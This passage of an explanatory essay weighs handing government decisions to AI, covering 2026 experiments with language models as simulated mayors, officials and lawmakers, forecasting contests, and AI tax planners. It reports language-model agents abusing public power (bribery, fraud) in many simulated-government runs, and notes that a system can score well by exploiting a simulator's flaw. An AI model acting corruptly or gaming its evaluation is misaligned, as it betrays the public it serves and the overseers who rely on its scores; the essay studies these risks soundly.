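Caputo draws a more hopeful lesson from government agencies in general. Legislators and judges often know less than the agencies they supervise, and an agency may drift from its purpose, so supervising one resembles supervising a capable AI system. To keep agencies in check, American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and requires the agency to hear from the public and give its true reasons. Courts check that the agency did so, even if they cannot judge the technical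 answer. Caputo thinks similar rules could govern AI, and that researchers may eventually understand an AI system's reasons better than anyone can understand a human official's. But his proposals are modest. In one example, which is closer to advice than to full delegation, an AI system works out when a company should test its models for danger, and a person may still have to accept or reject the result.

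### The comparison with people assisted by AI

The most serious objection to delegation is that officials could use AI to improve their own decisions, so an AI system should be compared with officials who have AI advice rather than with today's officials. Suppose, with invented figures, that the people who allocate hospital budgets waste €100 million a year. With an AI adviser they would waste €40 million, and the system on its own would waste €35 million. Giving the system control would save €65 million compared with today, but the government could save €60 million of that by giving officials the adviser. Handing over control would therefore save only €5 million more, which has to outweigh whatever people lose by doing so.

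This comparison weakens some of the five reasons more than others. An adviser can supply nearly all the benefit of handling more information, and it can show a minister what will happen in fifty years, though the minister may ignore it. Commitment and speed depend more on the system having authority to decide, since advice binds nobody and an official may need hours to read it. Impartiality falls in between. A corrupt minister will disregard an honest recommendation, but favouritism becomes much easier to spot if the law requires the government to publish the recommendation and the minister's reasons for departing from it.

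In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota favour assistance for a different reason. AI can summarise thousands of public comments and explain trade-offs in plain language, which gives citizens more influence over the decision. Their example is vTaiwan, a platform that used AI tools to help large numbers of people deliberate after Uber's arrival set taxi drivers against riders. They also claim that algorithms cannot decide between competing values. Taken literally, this is wrong, because any system with a figure for *w* does so every time it sets a price. Their objection is more convincing as a claim about who should choose *w* and answer to voters for it.

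Supporters of delegation can reply that officials who get advice from AI may stop making the decisions themselves. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to maximise employment. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. They were not necessarily careless, since the recommendations may have been good. But *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that the better a system performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. If so, a government that insists on using AI only to assist officials may end up delegating decisions to it anyway, while officials still take the blame for mistakes.

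Defenders of independent central banks also argue, as van ’t Klooster records, that evidence about the economy is often inconclusive and that experts find it hard to explain it to politicians without slipping in their own values. A minister may not realise how much judgement went into a tidy summary, so keeping the final decision may give the minister less control than it seems to.

Both replies are about how people use advice, which governments can study. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) recommends that central banks using AI be able to explain how far its output influenced their decisions. A ministry could record the same thing while comparing three arrangements on similar cases: officials alone, officials with an AI adviser, and the AI system alone. It would need to count how often the advised officials overruled the system and how often they were right to do so.

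## How do AI systems perform when tested as policymakers?

Four experiments published in 2026 put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of simulated governments or asked them to predict real policies. They mostly compared one AI set-up with another, which helps explain what makes these systems govern well or badly. None compared AI with human officials doing the same job, either alone or with an AI adviser, so the experiments don't show whether AI governs better than people. In forecasting, AI systems have competed directly with skilled humans, and by September 2026 the best systems were roughly level with them.

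### A simulated mayor in an epidemic

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, January 2026) gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the role of mayor of a city of one million people. Every week for most of a simulated year, the model saw the latest case numbers and chose how far to shut businesses, from 0 to 100%. Equations then determined how the disease spread over the next week.

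In the simpler of two simulated worlds, people ignore the disease unless the government acts. At the start of the outbreak, each infected person infects 0.2 others a day for ten days, or two people in total. Restrictions at level *G* (from 0 to 1) multiply that number by 1 − 0.8*G*. The outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other, so the mayor needs to set *G* above 0.625. In the other world, people also become cautious on their own, and 2,000 cases a day are enough to halve transmission even if every shop stays open.

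The researchers ran four versions of the mayor ten times in each world, 80 runs in all. The basic version reacted late. When they added a paragraph to its instructions explaining how infections, immunity and restrictions affect one another, total cases fell by about a third in both worlds. They also averaged the decisions of ten copies of the model. With the added paragraph, this cut cases by about half in the simpler world, but without it cases rose by about a third. Averaging copies of a model is therefore a poor way to correct an error they all share about how the problem works.

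The paragraph accurately described the simulator, whereas real mayors get conflicting advice, as Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge. A bigger problem is that they measured infections and forecasting errors but not economic damage. Judged on infections alone, the best mayor would shut the whole city until the end of the year. They instructed the model to keep the city open unless cases clearly justified restrictions, but let it decide how many prevented infections would justify closing shops for a week. In the second world, at least, the better-informed mayor seems to have done well by acting sooner rather than by restricting people more.

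### Models in official roles

Albania's government promised that Diella would end corruption in public tenders. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, March 2026) tested whether language models in official roles follow the rules. In each simulation, AI agents played between 21 and 28 institutions, such as the treasury, the central bank and the parliament. The simulations used three government templates, which are simplified scenarios and not models of real countries. The "communist" template had a powerful executive and central planning, the "socialist" one had an elected legislature and a mixed economy, and the "US federal" one had separate branches that check each other.

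The researchers ran each of six models 8 to 12 times under each template. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked 28,112 segments of the transcripts for abuse of public power for private benefit. A run failed if even one segment crossed the threshold. The table gives the share of runs that failed. For the Qwen models, the number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
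|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8) | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 (2) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the design of the government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost everywhere. The socialist template produced the fewest failures for both GPT-5 mini and Claude. But Claude did better under the communist template than the federal one, failing in four of ten runs rather than eight, though that gap could easily be chance, while GPT-5 mini did slightly better under the federal template. The researchers also suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any institutional design. Their results count against this, because Claude is far more capable than the small Qwen models and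 failed less often than any of them under every template.

The scoring can also magnify the judge's mistakes. When people checked 200 segments, they disagreed with 18% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge had missed about a quarter of the segments they considered corrupt. An average run had about 156 segments, and a judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest segments would fail more than half of honest runs of that length. The judge's real rate of false flags was probably lower, since Claude passed nine of its ten socialist runs. One of the rubric's examples of corruption also describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, so a run might fail because a model invented a corrupt character, even if no AI agent broke a rule.

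Claude failed four of its ten federal runs even on the strictest measure, which counts only severe cases of direct abuse such as bribery or fraud. The exact rates are unreliable, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI systems in public office will be honest.

### Communities that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) tests AI agents that make the rules they live under. Five agents fish in a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. The fish they leave behind double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Agents can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, impose fines, share savings or expel a member. Software tests each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects before they vote.

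A lake that holds 100 fish can supply 50 every round, because the remaining 50 double to 100. Five agents need only 35. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so it can supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents.

Rehm tested eight models five times each, for 40 runs per condition. In the plentiful lake, 52.5% of communities without laws lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving, compared with 75% of those that could legislate. That difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons. In the harshest lake, the figures were 0% and 2.5%, a difference of one community.

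Two changes each raised survival in the harshest lake to 27.5%, or eleven communities in forty. One let the models reason for longer before they proposed laws and voted, and the other gave the community a reserve of 100 units at the start. Rehm's measure doesn't count expulsion as a failure, so the survival rate alone doesn't show how the outcomes differed. All eleven successful communities with longer reasoning ended with fewer members, while ten of the eleven with a reserve kept all five.

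The votes also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the choice. Agents approved a law expelling a member 8.3% of the time when the preview named the victim, but 54.7% of the time when the same law took effect in a later round and the preview showed nobody leaving. Two-thirds of the explanations they gave for their votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents approved their own expulsion 91% of the time when given a short note about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when given one about self-interest. If a real authority used models like these, whoever wrote their instructions could steer its decisions without changing any law.

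### Predicting what real policies will do

These simulations have no real outcome to check against. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models' predictions with the record of real policies. It covers 1,233 laws, bills and other policies, mostly about AI. Models had to predict whether a proposal would pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it would affect, and whether each would gain or lose.

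The score for predictions about passage is the average of the accuracy on proposals that passed and the accuracy on those that failed, so random guessing gets 0.5. A model given only a description of the proposal scored 0.80. A simple rule based only on where the proposal came from scored 0.86, because some legislatures pass far more of their proposals than others. When the model was also given information about earlier events, it scored 0.89, only slightly better than the simple rule.

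Predicting who gains and who loses is closer to what a policymaker needs. A single model that saw the whole policy scored 0.77 at this, on a different measure where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.65 when the researchers gave each affected group its own AI agent, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised it only to 0.70. In one example, about American limits on chip exports to China, ten agents sent each other 270 arguments and none changed its position. The models were worse at identifying whom a policy would affect, scoring 0.39 before any extra training.

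A model can also appear to predict an event that was covered in its training data. Le and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, as their main model and tested it on policies from 2024 onwards. Because the model is old, the results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. The researchers still found only three failed proposals suitable for a fully clean test of predicting passage, so they have recorded 68 predictions to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

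### Forecasting against skilled people

For the same reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting claims that AI beats top forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. Open tournaments avoid the problem because everyone submits forecasts before the events happen. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten leading AI forecasters with ten human professionals on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A score of zero would mean the teams were equal. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the small human lead could be due to chance. An AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals in the 2026 comparison still beat every individual AI system.

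In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimates how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed at 2024. Good Judgment is a superforecasting firm with a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its estimate gets less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises the separate problem that on some questions, entrants receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. By 11 August, no human or AI entrant with enough results to test had reliably beaten that price, so a forecaster could do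 about as well by copying it.

On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches.

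Predicting what each option would do is one task in a public decision, and forecasting covers only part of it. Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen. A minister choosing between carbon prices of €60 and €90 needs to know what would happen under each, although only one will take effect. Accurate forecasts can even mislead people about a policy's effects. Governments close shops when an epidemic is getting worse, so a forecaster who expects many cases in weeks with closures will often be right, yet closures may still reduce cases.

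Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "what if" questions in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is using Freeciv to measure predictions about causes, because researchers can reload a saved position in the strategy game, change one decision and see what follows.

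### What a simulation leaves out

Researchers use simulations because a government can't restart a country to try a different policy. But a simulation only shows what would happen if its builders were right about how the world works. In the epidemic experiment, a full shutdown always cuts transmission by 80%, even in its tenth month. If real residents stopped complying after two months, an AI mayor that had done well in the simulator might do badly. Simulated tax systems and climate models also depend on their builders' assumptions. An AI system may also score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

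The simulated people are often language models too. In the corruption experiment, language models played every institution and also judged the results. Le and colleagues cite research that found groups role-played by language models agree too readily and misrepresent the people they stand for. They also cite a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people, 15 of which judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour looked plausible.

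Performance in rare crises is even harder to test. If a system makes a disastrous choice in one crisis out of every hundred, a government would need to watch it handle about 300 crises to have about a 95% chance of seeing such a choice (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). No country has that many real crises. A simulator can generate them, but only the kinds its builders thought of. The epidemic simulator changed transmission at random from day to day, but it never produced a new variant or a strike by nurses.

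### What would show that AI governs better

Better evidence would come from trials on real decisions that a government can easily reverse, such as the schedule for repairing potholes. At first, an AI system could make its choices in private while officials kept making the real ones. This would reveal obvious blunders and test the system's forecasts, but it would not show whether the system's schedule would have worked better than the officials' schedule, because nobody would have followed it.

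The city could then randomly assign each district to officials alone, officials with an AI adviser, or the AI system subject to a veto. Before the trial, the council would have to choose the outcomes to measure, the weight of each, how long the trial would run and how much harm would end it early. Otherwise supporters could wait for the results and pick whichever measure made the system look good. Independent evaluators should also look for harm that the score leaves out, such as streets that get worse because their residents never report potholes.

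The results of officials advised by an AI system and those of the system acting alone will often be the hardest to tell apart. In the invented hospital example, AI advice saved €60 million, and giving the system control saved only €5 million more. If results vary equally in each arrangement, detecting a difference one-twelfth as large takes about 144 times as many cases, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. A city might learn within a year that AI advice helps but still be unable to tell whether handing over the decision would help further.

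Even a very long trial would not be enough to evaluate an AI system on the largest decisions. A country usually has one national carbon price at a time, so evaluators have no comparison group. They could let an AI system set parking charges in randomly chosen districts, but success there would be weak evidence that the system should set a carbon price, which could close a steelworks.

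## Can an AI system design taxes and redistribution?

Researchers have tested whether AI can design taxes by letting AI systems set them in small artificial economies. The systems' tax rates often scored higher than the standard alternatives on a measure that people had chosen. But in the best-known project, when real people replaced the simulated workers, the AI's rates did no better on the main score than a standard economic formula.

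### How the AI Economist works

That project came mainly from the software company Salesforce. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) put four simulated workers on a map with wood and stone. A worker can gather materials, sell them to the others, or use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house. Building a house earns a worker between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on its skill. The workers learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's score rises with the coins it earns, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with the work it does. The least skilled workers learn to sell wood and stone, and the most skilled one learns to buy them and build houses.

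A separate program, the planner, sets the taxes. Each run has ten tax periods, and the planner sets the rates for seven income brackets at the start of each one. At the end of the period, the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on what everyone earns and owns, but not on how skilled they are or how hard they worked.

The planner also learns by trial and error. If it raises the tax on high incomes, the poorer workers receive more at first. Then the builder learns that extra houses are hardly worth the effort, so it builds fewer and buys less wood from the others. Revenue and the planner's score fall, so the planner tries different rates, and the workers adapt to those too.

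*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this training is unstable because each side's problem changes whenever the other side learns. An untrained planner sets tax rates almost at random, and a worker that keeps losing most of its income may learn that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

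### What the score rewards

The planner's objective function is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers own. Equality runs from 0, when one worker owns everything, to 1, when they all own the same amount. It is calculated from the Gini index, a common measure of inequality based on the gaps between every pair of people. For *N* people, equality is 1 − Gini × *N*/(*N* − 1).

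Very different societies can get the same score. Here are two invented ones with two people each:

- One person has 50 coins and the other has 50. The total is 100 and equality is 1, so the score is 100.
- One person has 50 coins and the other has 150. The total is 200, the Gini index is 0.25 and equality is 0.5, so the score is again 100.

The planner has no reason to prefer either society, but many people would prefer one. Some would choose the first because it is equal, and others the second because it is twice as rich and the poorer person is no worse off.

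With two people, the score is always twice what the poorer one has. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 points if it goes to the poorest, about 1.33 if it goes to the second poorest, 0.67 if it goes to the third, and nothing if it goes to the richest. The richest worker's coins count only if they reach someone else through taxes or trade. Choosing "equality times productivity" as the objective is therefore a political decision, like choosing *w* in the carbon-price example. The formula also ignores effort, so a society would score higher if everyone worked 50% longer to earn 10% more. The planner could pursue a different objective, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but someone would still have to choose it.

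### Results against the standard formula

The researchers compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes, US federal rates from 2018, and a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. The Saez formula gives the best rate to charge on the next euro that someone with a given income earns:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

*G* is the value that the government places on an extra euro for people above that income, on a scale where the average for everyone is 1. *a* is larger when many people earn about that income and few earn more. *e*, the elasticity, is how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the best rate is 62% when *e* is 0.25 but only 29% when *e* is 1. Two people who agree about fairness can therefore disagree about taxes if they disagree about *e*, which is hard to measure in a real economy.

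The AI planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. It taxed the highest incomes at a higher rate than the other systems did and left the least skilled workers with more.

The 16% partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. They trained the planner on the same score they used to judge it, whereas the Saez formula doesn't directly maximise that score. They also had to estimate *e* from the simulation's records. In a revised study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), they tried many values of *e* and used the one that worked best for the formula. The planner's lead was then about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. They also tested a much simpler economy, in which 100 workers each make a single decision and nobody trades. The planner and the formula produced nearly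 the same tax rates there, which is reassuring because the formula was designed for economies like that.

The 2020 study also had people in the United States play a version of the game online for real money. In the 51 games that the researchers used for the main score, the AI's tax rates did better than having no taxes, but only about as well as the Saez rates. In another 60 games, the AI's rates beat every alternative on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People also behaved differently from the simulated workers, and some blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners. The researchers had to remove trading because they couldn't find a version that players could use easily. They also kept the AI's rates fixed throughout each game, so the trial tested a tax schedule proposed by an AI rather than continuing AI control over taxes.

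Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse using their tax schedule in the real economy. In 2021 they repeated that their results were not ready for use as policy, and warned that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use the AI's results to avoid responsibility.

A finance minister who proposed these rates would also struggle to explain them. In the main example from 2021, the planner charged its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and some of its lowest on incomes between 160 and 510. If a coin stands for $1,000, as it did in 2020, a nurse earning $60,000 would pay a higher rate on her next dollar than a lawyer earning $400,000. Zheng and colleagues say that the simulated economies are too complex for anyone to explain the schedules intuitively.

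The AI Economist is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its small simulated economy. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), for example, tests a newer planner on four simulated workers gathering wood and stone. Such work can improve the planner without making the workers behave more like real taxpayers.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that predicting the effects of a new policy from how people behaved under an old one is risky, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose 1,000 surgeons each earn €200,000 and pay 30% of it in tax, which raises €60 million. If the government doubles the rate to 60%, the forecast based on past earnings is €120 million. But some surgeons stop working weekends, and others arrange to be paid through a company.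 If their taxable income falls to an average of €120,000, the tax raises €72 million.

Two-level learning partly solves this problem, because the simulated workers adapt to every tax the planner tries. They even learned to avoid tax in ways that nobody had programmed. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in each period and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 and then nothing pays only 70. In the simulation, the most skilled worker learned to alternate between high and low earnings. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, because it had trained with workers who did this. A government could use a similar simulation to look for loopholes before it passes a tax law, without giving an AI system any authority.

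The 2021 study also shows that estimates based on past records can be far off. A standard statistical estimate put *e* at about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best when the researchers set it to about 3. They think much of the gap arose because the workers depended on one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled worker bought less wood and stone. The poorest workers then earned less, even though they never made enough to pay the higher rate.

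Zheng and colleagues claim that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". That is true only for responses that the simulation allows. Its workers can't move abroad, set up a company, hide income or vote the planner out, as real people could. They also pursue their own interests as well as they have learned to, whereas real people may misunderstand a tax or resent it. The planner can try millions of terrible tax rates on simulated workers, but no government could do that to its citizens, so it would have to train the planner in a simulation and hope that real taxpayers responded in the same way.

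Someone therefore still has to guess how people will react, but now does so when deciding what simulated workers want and can do. Even a good guess could become outdated if people start using AI agents to manage their work and money. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) discusses how to tax people who delegate to such agents.

### Letting players vote on the rules

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to design rules that people would vote for. They tried to avoid choosing the objective themselves, so they did not give the system a definition of fairness.

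The researchers used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive the same smaller amount, such as 2 coins each (in some versions everyone receives 10). Players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a set of rules determines how to divide it. If the rules split the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 coins from it (1.6 ÷ 4), so each player is tempted to contribute nothing and still share in what the others contribute.

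Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and each poor player contributes both of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows how three traditional sets of rules would divide it, and how the AI's rules did in votes against each across all versions of the game.

| Rules | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rules instead |
|---|---|---|---|
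| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 513 of 776 (66.1%) |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |

The last set of rules rewards poor players who give everything they have. But the rich player in this example keeps 5 coins and receives 2.5, finishing the round with 7.5, and would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the real games, rich players tended to contribute less under these rules, which left less for everyone.

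To design more popular rules, the researchers first trained simulated players to imitate people in earlier games. The AI system then tried out rules on these players and adjusted the rules to win more of their votes. The result was close to the last set of rules in the table, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half their coins. This rewarded poor players for giving a large part of the little they had, and it penalized freeloading. The researchers also kept the system simple enough to show in a chart how it would divide the fund, which makes its rules much easier to defend in public than the AI Economist's tax schedule.

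The study also compared the AI with people doing the same job, which few of these experiments do. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players then tried both the AI's rules and the human referees, and gave the AI's rules about 63% of their votes. The human referees tended to under-reward poor players who contributed generously. But they were amateurs with three practice games and no AI adviser, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with experienced officials.

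### What winning the vote shows

The players could vote from experience, because they had spent ten rounds under each set of rules with real money at stake. Most voters have to judge a tax reform before they have lived under it. The players also had a reason to vote honestly, because voting for the rules they preferred raised the chance of playing the final rounds under them.

The result is still narrow. Players chose between two sets of rules at a time, and the researchers picked the rivals. The best predictor of a player's vote was which rules they thought would earn them more, so the votes mostly measured self-interest rather than a considered view of justice. The AI's advantage over its strongest rival also disappeared where redistribution mattered most. When the three poorer players received only 2 or 4 coins, the AI's rules won 47.4% of the votes, which is consistent with a tie. Their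 best result against that rival was 64.5%, when everyone started with the same amount.

Maximising votes can also harm minorities. Suppose a new rule gives three players one extra coin each and takes five from the fourth. The group loses two coins overall, but the rule wins by three votes to one.

The formula the researchers used to predict votes during training makes this worse. It compares what a player receives under the two sets of rules, relative to the coins they started with. A player who gets one unit more under the AI's rules has about an 80% chance of voting for those rules, while a player who gets five units less has about a 0.1% chance. Taking another five units from the second player lowers the expected vote count by at most a thousandth of a vote, so training does almost nothing to discourage it.

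In this game, the rich player is in the minority but has some protection, because the others need that player's money. The researchers showed this by training another version of the system with simulated players who learned only to maximise their own earnings. This version paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. When real people played under its rules, the rich player soon stopped contributing, the group earned less, and 57.2% of players preferred the original AI's rules. The AI Economist may have the same weakness, because its simulated workers also learn only to serve their own interests.

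Many real minorities have no such leverage. People who are too ill to work pay little tax, so a government could cut their benefits without losing much revenue or many votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the objective. But the designers would then have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, a choice they had hoped to leave to voters. The researchers also say that their results don't support "AI government", citing Sætra's defence of AI technocracy as an example of the idea. They want AI to propose rules and people to decide whether to adopt them.

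### Workers made from language models

A newer approach replaces the simulated workers with large language models that play characters. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) created 100 workers with skills based on US census data and short biographies, such as a teacher, a gig worker or an entrepreneur. The workers chose how many hours to work each week, and another language model set the tax rates. The researchers showed the models a written record of their past choices and how well those had worked, instead of putting them through the long training that the AI Economist needed.

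The planner aimed to maximise the workers' total well-being, with more weight on those who earned less. In one test, its taxes scored 93% higher than current US federal rates. The score included a penalty whenever a worker was dissatisfied with the tax system, so part of the gain may come from pleasing the characters in the biographies.

Saez's approach did better than the AI planner in Karten and colleagues' detailed results, although their paper's summary says the planner improved on it. In the same test, a schedule meant to represent Saez's approach scored 114% higher than US rates, and a Saez schedule also scored highest in a test with simpler taxes. The researchers found both schedules by starting from the planner's answer and improving it, so the schedules are not fully independent of the planner, but they do show that it missed better options. Most experiments used a small model from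 2024. In a separate comparison, larger models came closer to the best possible score, so a planner built on the models of late 2026 might do better.

Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting for each other and set taxes that suited them, which left the third about 25% worse off. Among 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Well-being jumped when voters happened to choose a good tax policy and drifted when they chose a bad one.

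Many of these characters' opinions come straight from their biographies, which a language model generated from statistics about the US population, so having jobs, ages and opinions does not necessarily make them more realistic than the AI Economist's gatherers and builders. In the entrepreneur's biography, higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", and the entrepreneur became dissatisfied with taxes when working long hours. This shows that the model can follow a description, but not how real entrepreneurs respond to a tax rise. The simulated incomes match census data closely, but a simulation can get incomes right and still be wrong about who will work less after a tax rise. The simulated workers also adjust their hours immediately and never gain new skills, so the simulation cannot show whether a higher tax would discourage someone from training as a doctor.

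A better test would use a real tax change. Researchers could describe the old and new rates to the simulated workers, record how their hours and incomes change, and compare the results with what real taxpayers did. They would need a reform too recent or too obscure to appear in the model's training data.

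## Could AI planning replace markets?

The AI planners in the tax experiments set tax rates, while the workers decided what to gather, build and trade. A central planner would make those decisions too, determining how much steel, bread and housing a country produces and who gets it. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could do this well. AI weakens some of the objections because it can calculate an allocation quickly and learn things that only local people used to know. But it does much less to give people a reason to tell the planner the truth or to discover anything new.

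### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. The planner then cannot tell whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a bridge or in a tractor.

Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. Lange's board would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything left unsold, as a market does. He later thought computers had made these adjustments unnecessary. In a 1967 passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*, he proposed putting the equations on an electronic computer, which would solve them "in less than a second".

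The best-known objection came from Friedrich Hayek, who thought the planner would never have the right numbers to put into the equations.

### What prices carry

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts are scattered among millions of people. A panel of experts may well have the best scientific knowledge, but it will not have what Hayek calls knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to leave half-empty or which machine is standing idle this week. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't easily put it into words. A foreman may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to describe the sound.

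Hayek argues that such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location. A ministry that counts 10,000 tonnes of timber may not know that half is too damp to build with. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things change, so a planner who received a perfect report on Monday would need another on Tuesday if a supplier failed to deliver.

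Hayek concludes that the people on the spot have to make the decisions. They know little about the rest of the economy, so they learn what they need from prices. His example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and everyone who buys tin uses less of it, without needing to know which happened.

In a hypothetical example, a mine closes and leaves a country 20 tonnes short of the tin its factories want. A cannery could replace that much tin with aluminium at an extra cost of €5 a kilo. A company that makes solder, the metal that joins electronic parts, would lose €30 for every kilo it went without. Once the shortage pushes up the price of tin by more than €5 a kilo, the cannery switches and the solder maker keeps buying. The shortage costs €100,000 instead of the €600,000 it would have cost if the solder maker had gone without, and neither company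 needs to know about the other.

Hayek did not claim that markets adjust perfectly, and prices also leave things out. The price of coal does not include the damage from burning it unless a government adds a charge, and a rich family that wants to heat its pool can outbid a poor family that wants to heat its home. A planner could in principle do better on both problems, so it matters how much of Hayek's argument AI overturns.

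### Three problems for a planner

Replacing the market for tin would mean solving three separate problems, one of which is computation. Given the figures of €5 and €30, it is easy to see that the cannery should give up its tin. But a whole economy has millions of products, many of them used to make others, so the calculation is enormous. Of the three problems, this is the one that more computing power directly addresses, so Lange was right that computers would help with it.

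The planner also has to obtain the figures. The €5 depends on what an aluminium supplier told the cannery's manager this morning, and a faster computer doesn't record that conversation. AI can help, for example by reading the manager's emails or estimating the cost from past orders.

The hardest problem is giving people a reason to reveal what they know, or to find it out in the first place. If a planner asks both companies what they would lose, the cannery will be tempted to say €40 a kilo to keep its tin. A planner that believes this will take the tin from the solder maker, and the shortage will cost €600,000. In a market, the cannery gains nothing by exaggerating, because it would go on paying more for tin than it needed to. The manager also rang the aluminium supplier only because the cannery would profit from a cheaper material. Hayek saw that any system needs such "inducements". A planner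 could audit companies and fine those that lie, but it would need to know roughly what the truth was, and it could not use an audit to find a saving that nobody had looked for.

### Project Cybersyn

In the early 1970s, Chile tried to use a computer to help manage part of its economy. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to run them. Fernando Flores, a young official, asked the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help.

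In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Eden Medina describes the design of a system with four parts. Factories would send production figures to Santiago every day by telex, a network of machines for typed messages. Software on a single mainframe would detect unusual changes and classify each as a blip or the start of a trend. A simulator would let officials try out economic policies, and an operations room would show them the results.

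Cybersyn was therefore built to advise. Its software might have warned officials that output at a cement plant was falling, but the officials would have decided what to do about it. Beer also wanted to use local knowledge instead of replacing it. He recommended that workers design the models of their own factories, because they knew those factories best.

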